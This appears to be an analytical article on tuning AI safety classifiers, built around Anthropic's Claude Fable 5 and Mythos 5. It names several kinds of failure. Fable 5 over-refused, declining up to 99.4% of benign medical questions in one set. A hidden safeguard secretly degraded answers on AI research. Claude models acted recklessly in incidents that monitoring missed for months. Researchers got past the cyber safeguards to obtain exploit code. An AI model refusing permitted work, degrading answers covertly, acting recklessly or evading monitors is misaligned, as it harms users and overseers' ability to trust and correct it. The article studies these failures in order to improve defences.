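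Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can request an outside review of the Risk Reports. It had not done so when the August report appeared, and thezvi recommends that it do so next time. The only review The Next Web describes came from Claude Mythos 5, which had access to internal messages, documents and code and finished in 24 minutes. Its review described the report as candid overall but one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". The review also noted a conflict of interest, because a Claude model was reviewing an assessment of Claude models. The same objection applies to using Sonnet 5 to look for harm in conversations with other Claude models.

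Outside pressure had more effect on the second inquiry. Anthropic searched in July because OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar (2026) asked Anthropic which period, models and types of test the search had covered, and whether it could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. The search had missed a fourth, which Anthropic discovered in August, seven months after it happened. It found the incident because it was gathering transcripts to share with METR for an outside check that had not yet begun.

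thezvi draws a broader lesson from the delay. In the Risk Report, Anthropic argues that its monitoring would reveal it if its models were behaving very badly. thezvi replies that Anthropic noticed none of the break-ins until events at OpenAI led it to look back.

In July, Anthropic had described the incidents mainly as operational failures in which the models believed they were in a simulation. After closer study, it withdrew that claim in September as too strong and found that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. For this analysis, it relied heavily on language models to grade what the Claude models had written, and it could not check all of the grades. It trusts comparisons between experimental conditions more than any single rate. Percentages from a single classifier call for the same caution.

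Under the agreement, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The investigation was to last eight weeks, with an option to extend it. METR is therefore far better placed than the public to ask for the scores behind each flag, the thresholds and the exact classifier versions. With these, it could work out how narrowly each safeguard caught or missed an incident, and how many harmless exercises would have scored as high as the incidents.

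Anthropic has also published the whole Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can run another company's classifier on it, or an open one such as gpt-oss-safeguard, and see whether it detects the attack. No transcript has been published from the feedback platforms, where the conversations belong to tens of thousands of contractors and the dangerous ones could be harmful to publish. An outside reviewer could still test the scan of those platforms without publishing any conversations, by adding some whose correct classification is known to the stored ones and counting how many of them Sonnet 5 flags.

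## Deciding whether to move the threshold or retrain the classifier

Each cause of failure calls for a different repair, and a repair aimed at the wrong cause can leave the fault in place.

| What failed | Repair |
|---|---|
| The filter did not run, or received the wrong input | Fix the software around the classifier |
| The rules did not cover the content | Rewrite the rules, and retrain the classifier if it learned the old ones |
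| The classifier | Retrain it, replace it or add a second one |
| The threshold | Move it |
| The action | Fix it, or set one up |

An operator can move a threshold in minutes and move it back if the change goes badly. Retraining usually takes weeks, and the new version may give low scores to harmful messages that the old one caught. Trying the threshold first therefore makes sense if a tolerable setting would have prevented the error. If the classifier itself is at fault, the operator can still lower the threshold as a stopgap and accept more false alarms until the retrained version is ready.

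### Recalibration keeps the order of the scores

Some repairs look like changes to the classifier but only do what a new threshold would do. Temperature scaling is one, and Platt scaling is a more general version of it. The operator uses labelled examples to fit two numbers, a and b:

new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × z + b))), where z is again the log-odds of the old score

As long as a is positive, the messages stay in the same order by score, as they do under temperature scaling, so any threshold on the new scores flags exactly the same messages as some threshold on the old ones.

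In the invented filter, which has a threshold of 0.80, setting both a and b to 1 raises message A's score from 0.74 to 0.89, so the filter now catches it. But the filter also flags every other message that used to score about 0.60 or more, and lowering the threshold to 0.60 would have had the same result. Message B's score rises only from 0.12 to 0.27, so it still gets through, and catching it would cause as many false alarms as before.

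Retraining can change how messages rank. Suppose a harmless message scored 0.40 and B scored 0.12, so any threshold low enough to flag B also flagged the harmless message. If a retrained classifier gives B 0.85 and the harmless message 0.10, any threshold between those scores separates them. Recalibration can reduce only the part of a filter's loss that the earlier split attributed to the threshold, and the threshold tuning that OpenAI promised has the same limit.

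Recalibrating scores separately for each language can change whether a Polish message ranks above a Portuguese one. Setting a separate threshold for each language can in effect do the same. Neither changes the order of messages within a language.

Adding a second classifier also changes how inputs are ranked, without retraining the first. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the raw values from a probe and a small language-model classifier. On attacks by red-teamers, this combination did better than either one alone, and better than two language-model classifiers combined. The probe and the language-model classifier differed more in how they ranked the attacks than the two language-model classifiers did, so each could make up for more of the other's mistakes.

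### Trying a threshold on logged scores

An operator with logged scores can count how many past messages a new threshold would have flagged, without rerunning the classifier. Moderation API's *Thresholds*, the documentation for a commercial filtering service, describes a slider on a chart of recent scores, with counters showing how many items would become flagged or unflagged. A shift of five points can affect hundreds of items if many scores are near the threshold. Moderation API advises developers to change one setting at a time so they can tell which change made the review queue longer or shorter.

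The counters don't show whether those items are harmful, so reviewers still have to label a sample. The service can also suggest thresholds that best match moderators' past decisions. But its examples come from the review queue, so the suggestions don't account for harmful messages that scored too low to be queued. Maximising agreement also gives misses and false alarms equal weight, though few operators consider them equally bad.

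If a filter has two classifiers, the operator has to test their thresholds together. Anthropic's first *Constitutional Classifiers* checked prompts and answers separately. The researchers tried many combinations of the two thresholds and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping the whole system's false alarms below set limits.

Even with good labels, logged traffic is an imperfect guide to how a new threshold will perform. When the old filter stopped a conversation, its record ends there. A higher threshold would have let some of these conversations continue, but the log has no scores for the messages that would have followed. The sample also becomes less representative as users and their requests change. For Claude Fable 5 and models of similar or greater ability, Anthropic keeps traffic for 30 days, partly to find false alarms, and then deletes almost all of it. The sample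 is therefore recent, but an attack from three months ago will be missing unless someone saved it.

### Running a new classifier without letting it act

A new classifier has no logged scores, but the operator can collect some through a shadow deployment, in which it scores live traffic while the old classifier still makes the decisions. Cunningham and colleagues tested their final filter this way on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. The filter would have refused 0.05% of requests. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the first Constitutional Classifiers had raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

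The 0.05% includes correct flags as well as false alarms, and it doesn't measure misses. A shadow deployment also can't show how people would respond to the new filter, because it doesn't block anyone. Attackers start looking for a way round a defence once it stops them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also had red-teamers attack the filter, and they found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. An earlier version had five in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would find one or none about half the time, so the comparison is weak evidence that the final version is harder to beat.

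Ordinary users adapt too. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* tells users that editing a blocked message often helps. After a few weeks of a stricter filter, the traffic will contain reworded requests that were not in the old log.

Once the operator has tuned the threshold or the classifier to catch a well-known attack that the filter missed, catching that attack is little evidence that the repair works. Both tests therefore also need other attacks that nobody used in the repair.

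### Claude Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use, but with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on its answers to copy its abilities). When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user saw a notice. A weaker answer is less annoying than a refusal, so Anthropic could justify more false alarms than it could with a filter that refuses flagged requests.

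Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the cyber classifiers to trigger on "a set of requests that we know are likely benign". The company calls this range of requests the safety margin, and made it much larger than for any earlier model. Most requests in biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8.

In a post about rating jailbreaks, Anthropic writes that it can "adjust the size of the safety margin". This suggests moving a threshold, though training a classifier on examples that label borderline requests as harmful could have the same effect. For the launch, Anthropic describes both new classifiers and a cautious setting. It publishes no scores or thresholds, so outsiders can confirm only that the filter was strict.

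Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This flag rate includes correct flags, and the average doesn't show how widely the rate varies between users. If 3% of sessions were about biology and the classifiers flagged all of them, the average could still be below 5%.

### Complaints and an outside test

*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in Understanding AI, reports that its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch and got a downgrade. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 answered the question normally. Anthropic may have changed something in between, or the question may have scored close to the threshold and fallen on the other side of it the second time. The classifier's score from each day would have helped to show which explanation was right.

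The immunologist Derya Unutmaz said standard cancer terms had triggered the safeguards, according to ilsoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that even Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. They gave Fable 5 eight sets of medical questions before Anthropic updated its biology classifier, and the model refused a substantial share of the questions in six of the sets.

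| Test | Content | Questions | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| RareBench | Diagnosing rare diseases from symptoms | 1,122 | 99.4% |
| PathVQA | Images of tissue | 171 | 41.5% |
| PubMedQA | Research abstracts | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedQA | US medical licensing exam | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist exams | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist exams with images | 400 | 8.0% |

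Two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions in each of the four text-only sets. Okonkwo and colleagues note that diagnosing an inherited disease looks nothing like the dangerous work Anthropic describes. They also note that external testing can't establish the cause.

The classifier's rules are one plausible cause of the refusals, since Anthropic had said that most biology requests would fall back. In MedQA, the refusals were mainly of basic science questions. Based on the published shares, Fable 5 refused about 30% of the questions from the exam's first, preclinical step and about 3% of the rest. If the rules told the classifier to flag biology in general, many of these refusals were correct under them, and the fix was to rewrite the rules.

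Other results look more like a classifier or threshold problem. Of three cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder, Fable 5 answered two and refused one. When the researchers repeated the refused RareBench questions without the clinical role in the prompt, it still refused 90.7% of them. If most of those questions had scored just above the threshold, the new wording would probably have gotten more of them answered. This is a guess, though, because each question was run only once with each prompt and the researchers had no classifier scores.

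They also found that no refused question went to Opus 4.8, which seemed to contradict Anthropic's description. The help page says developers who connect to the model directly have to set up the fallback themselves, which probably explains the result. Until they do, they get a reply with a stop reason, and the page doesn't mention a score.

### When a new action requires a wider classifier

Another safeguard covered requests about building advanced AI models, and Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. At launch, the safeguard secretly made Fable 5's answers worse. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and replaced this with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8.

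This changed the action, but Anthropic warned that it could also mean more false alarms while the company refined the classifiers. According to a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, this is because people can probe a safeguard they can see, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can have a narrower target. Users can verify the new action because a notice appears, but they can't see how the classifier changed or whether Anthropic also moved a threshold.

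### The suspension and the new cyber classifier

On June 12, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, written code that showed how to exploit one. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

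Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the reported behaviour. The company says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't mention changing the threshold. But a lower threshold would also have blocked more attacks and more harmless code, so users who suddenly get more fallbacks can't tell whether the classifier or the threshold changed.

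The 99% figure covers one famous miss. Anthropic built the classifier to stop this technique, and the figure doesn't show how well it stops others. Anthropic also says that government testers found both the old and new safeguards extremely strong, but it gives no error rates from those tests.

### The biology update

In early August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It says it rewrote the rules with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, consulted experts, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, which is now Claude Opus 5.

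Anthropic therefore describes new rules and a new classifier. A diagram in the post also shows the boundary between allowed and blocked requests moving towards the dangerous end. Retraining, a higher threshold, or both could have moved it. We can't tell which from the 85% figure alone, as this table of invented numbers shows.

| | Before | After raising the threshold | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
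| Harmless requests flagged | 900 | 90 | 55 |
| Dangerous requests flagged | 100 | 60 | 95 |
| All flags | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |
| New misses | | 40 | 5 |

Raising the threshold and retraining the classifier both reduce flags by 85%, but raising the threshold lets through eight times as many dangerous requests. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't give the miss rate needed to distinguish the effect of retraining from that of a higher threshold.

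The 85% also refers to different things in different posts. In August it referred to all biology-related fallbacks. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both can be right if such requests made up nearly all the fallbacks, but neither post gives that share.

Outsiders could check part of the claim by repeating the medical tests. If the 85% reduction held for MedQA, refusals would drop from 222 to about 33. Measuring the misses is much harder because it requires dangerous questions and experts who can judge the answers.

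### Fable 5.1 and a change of rules

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic says that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Part of the reduction comes from a new rule that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. The post calls the 60% a reduction in false positives, which overstates the improvement because flagging a request to find vulnerabilities was correct under the old rule.

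The system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic's safety report on the model, says that the company chose "a wider safety margin" because the model is better at hacking. It also reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. Both are possible if the rules have become narrower or the classifier ranks requests better. Anthropic says that it changed the rules and made the safeguards more precise, but not whether it retrained the classifier, moved the threshold or did both. A developer can check the new rule by asking Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in their own code, but can't check the rest without the classifier's scores.

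### Was the wide margin worth it?

Anthropic justifies the margin by how bad a miss could be. An operator who considers a miss 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm should flag any request with at least about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Almost everything the filter flags will then be harmless, but that alone doesn't mean the classifier or the threshold is at fault. In biology, Anthropic believes that misuse could be catastrophic and that dangerous work is hard to tell from useful work. The blood pressure drug captopril, for instance, came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the large majority who never ask about biology. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier reaches requests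 that were probably harmless anyway.

The filter mostly harmed the people it blocked. Anthropic says Mythos 5 made parts of its own drug design work about ten times faster, yet it advises professional biologists and drug developers not to rely on Fable 5. Goldman quotes Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, mocking a model that won't help with AI for cancer research. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden limits on AI research "appalling". He objected to losing access and to not being told, and the visible fallback addresses only the second objection. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic also charges for requests that its biology classifier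 blocks before any answer appears, so some users pay for false alarms.

The margin is easiest to justify where Fable 5 can do something dangerous that other models can't, which wasn't true of the technique that led to the suspension. In Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration. By that account, the new classifier added false alarms in everyday programming to block something an attacker could get from other models. Anthropic proposes to rate jailbreaks partly by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, and it could use the same standard to judge whether its false alarms are justified.

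Vetting users can reduce the conflict without a better classifier. A question about growing a virus is less likely to be harmful if it comes from a vaccine laboratory whose identity Anthropic has checked. That justifies a higher threshold for the laboratory, or no block at all. Anthropic has enrolled the first participants in such a programme for the life sciences, with safeguards designed for professional research. Until the programme opens more widely, most biologists get the same filter as everyone else.
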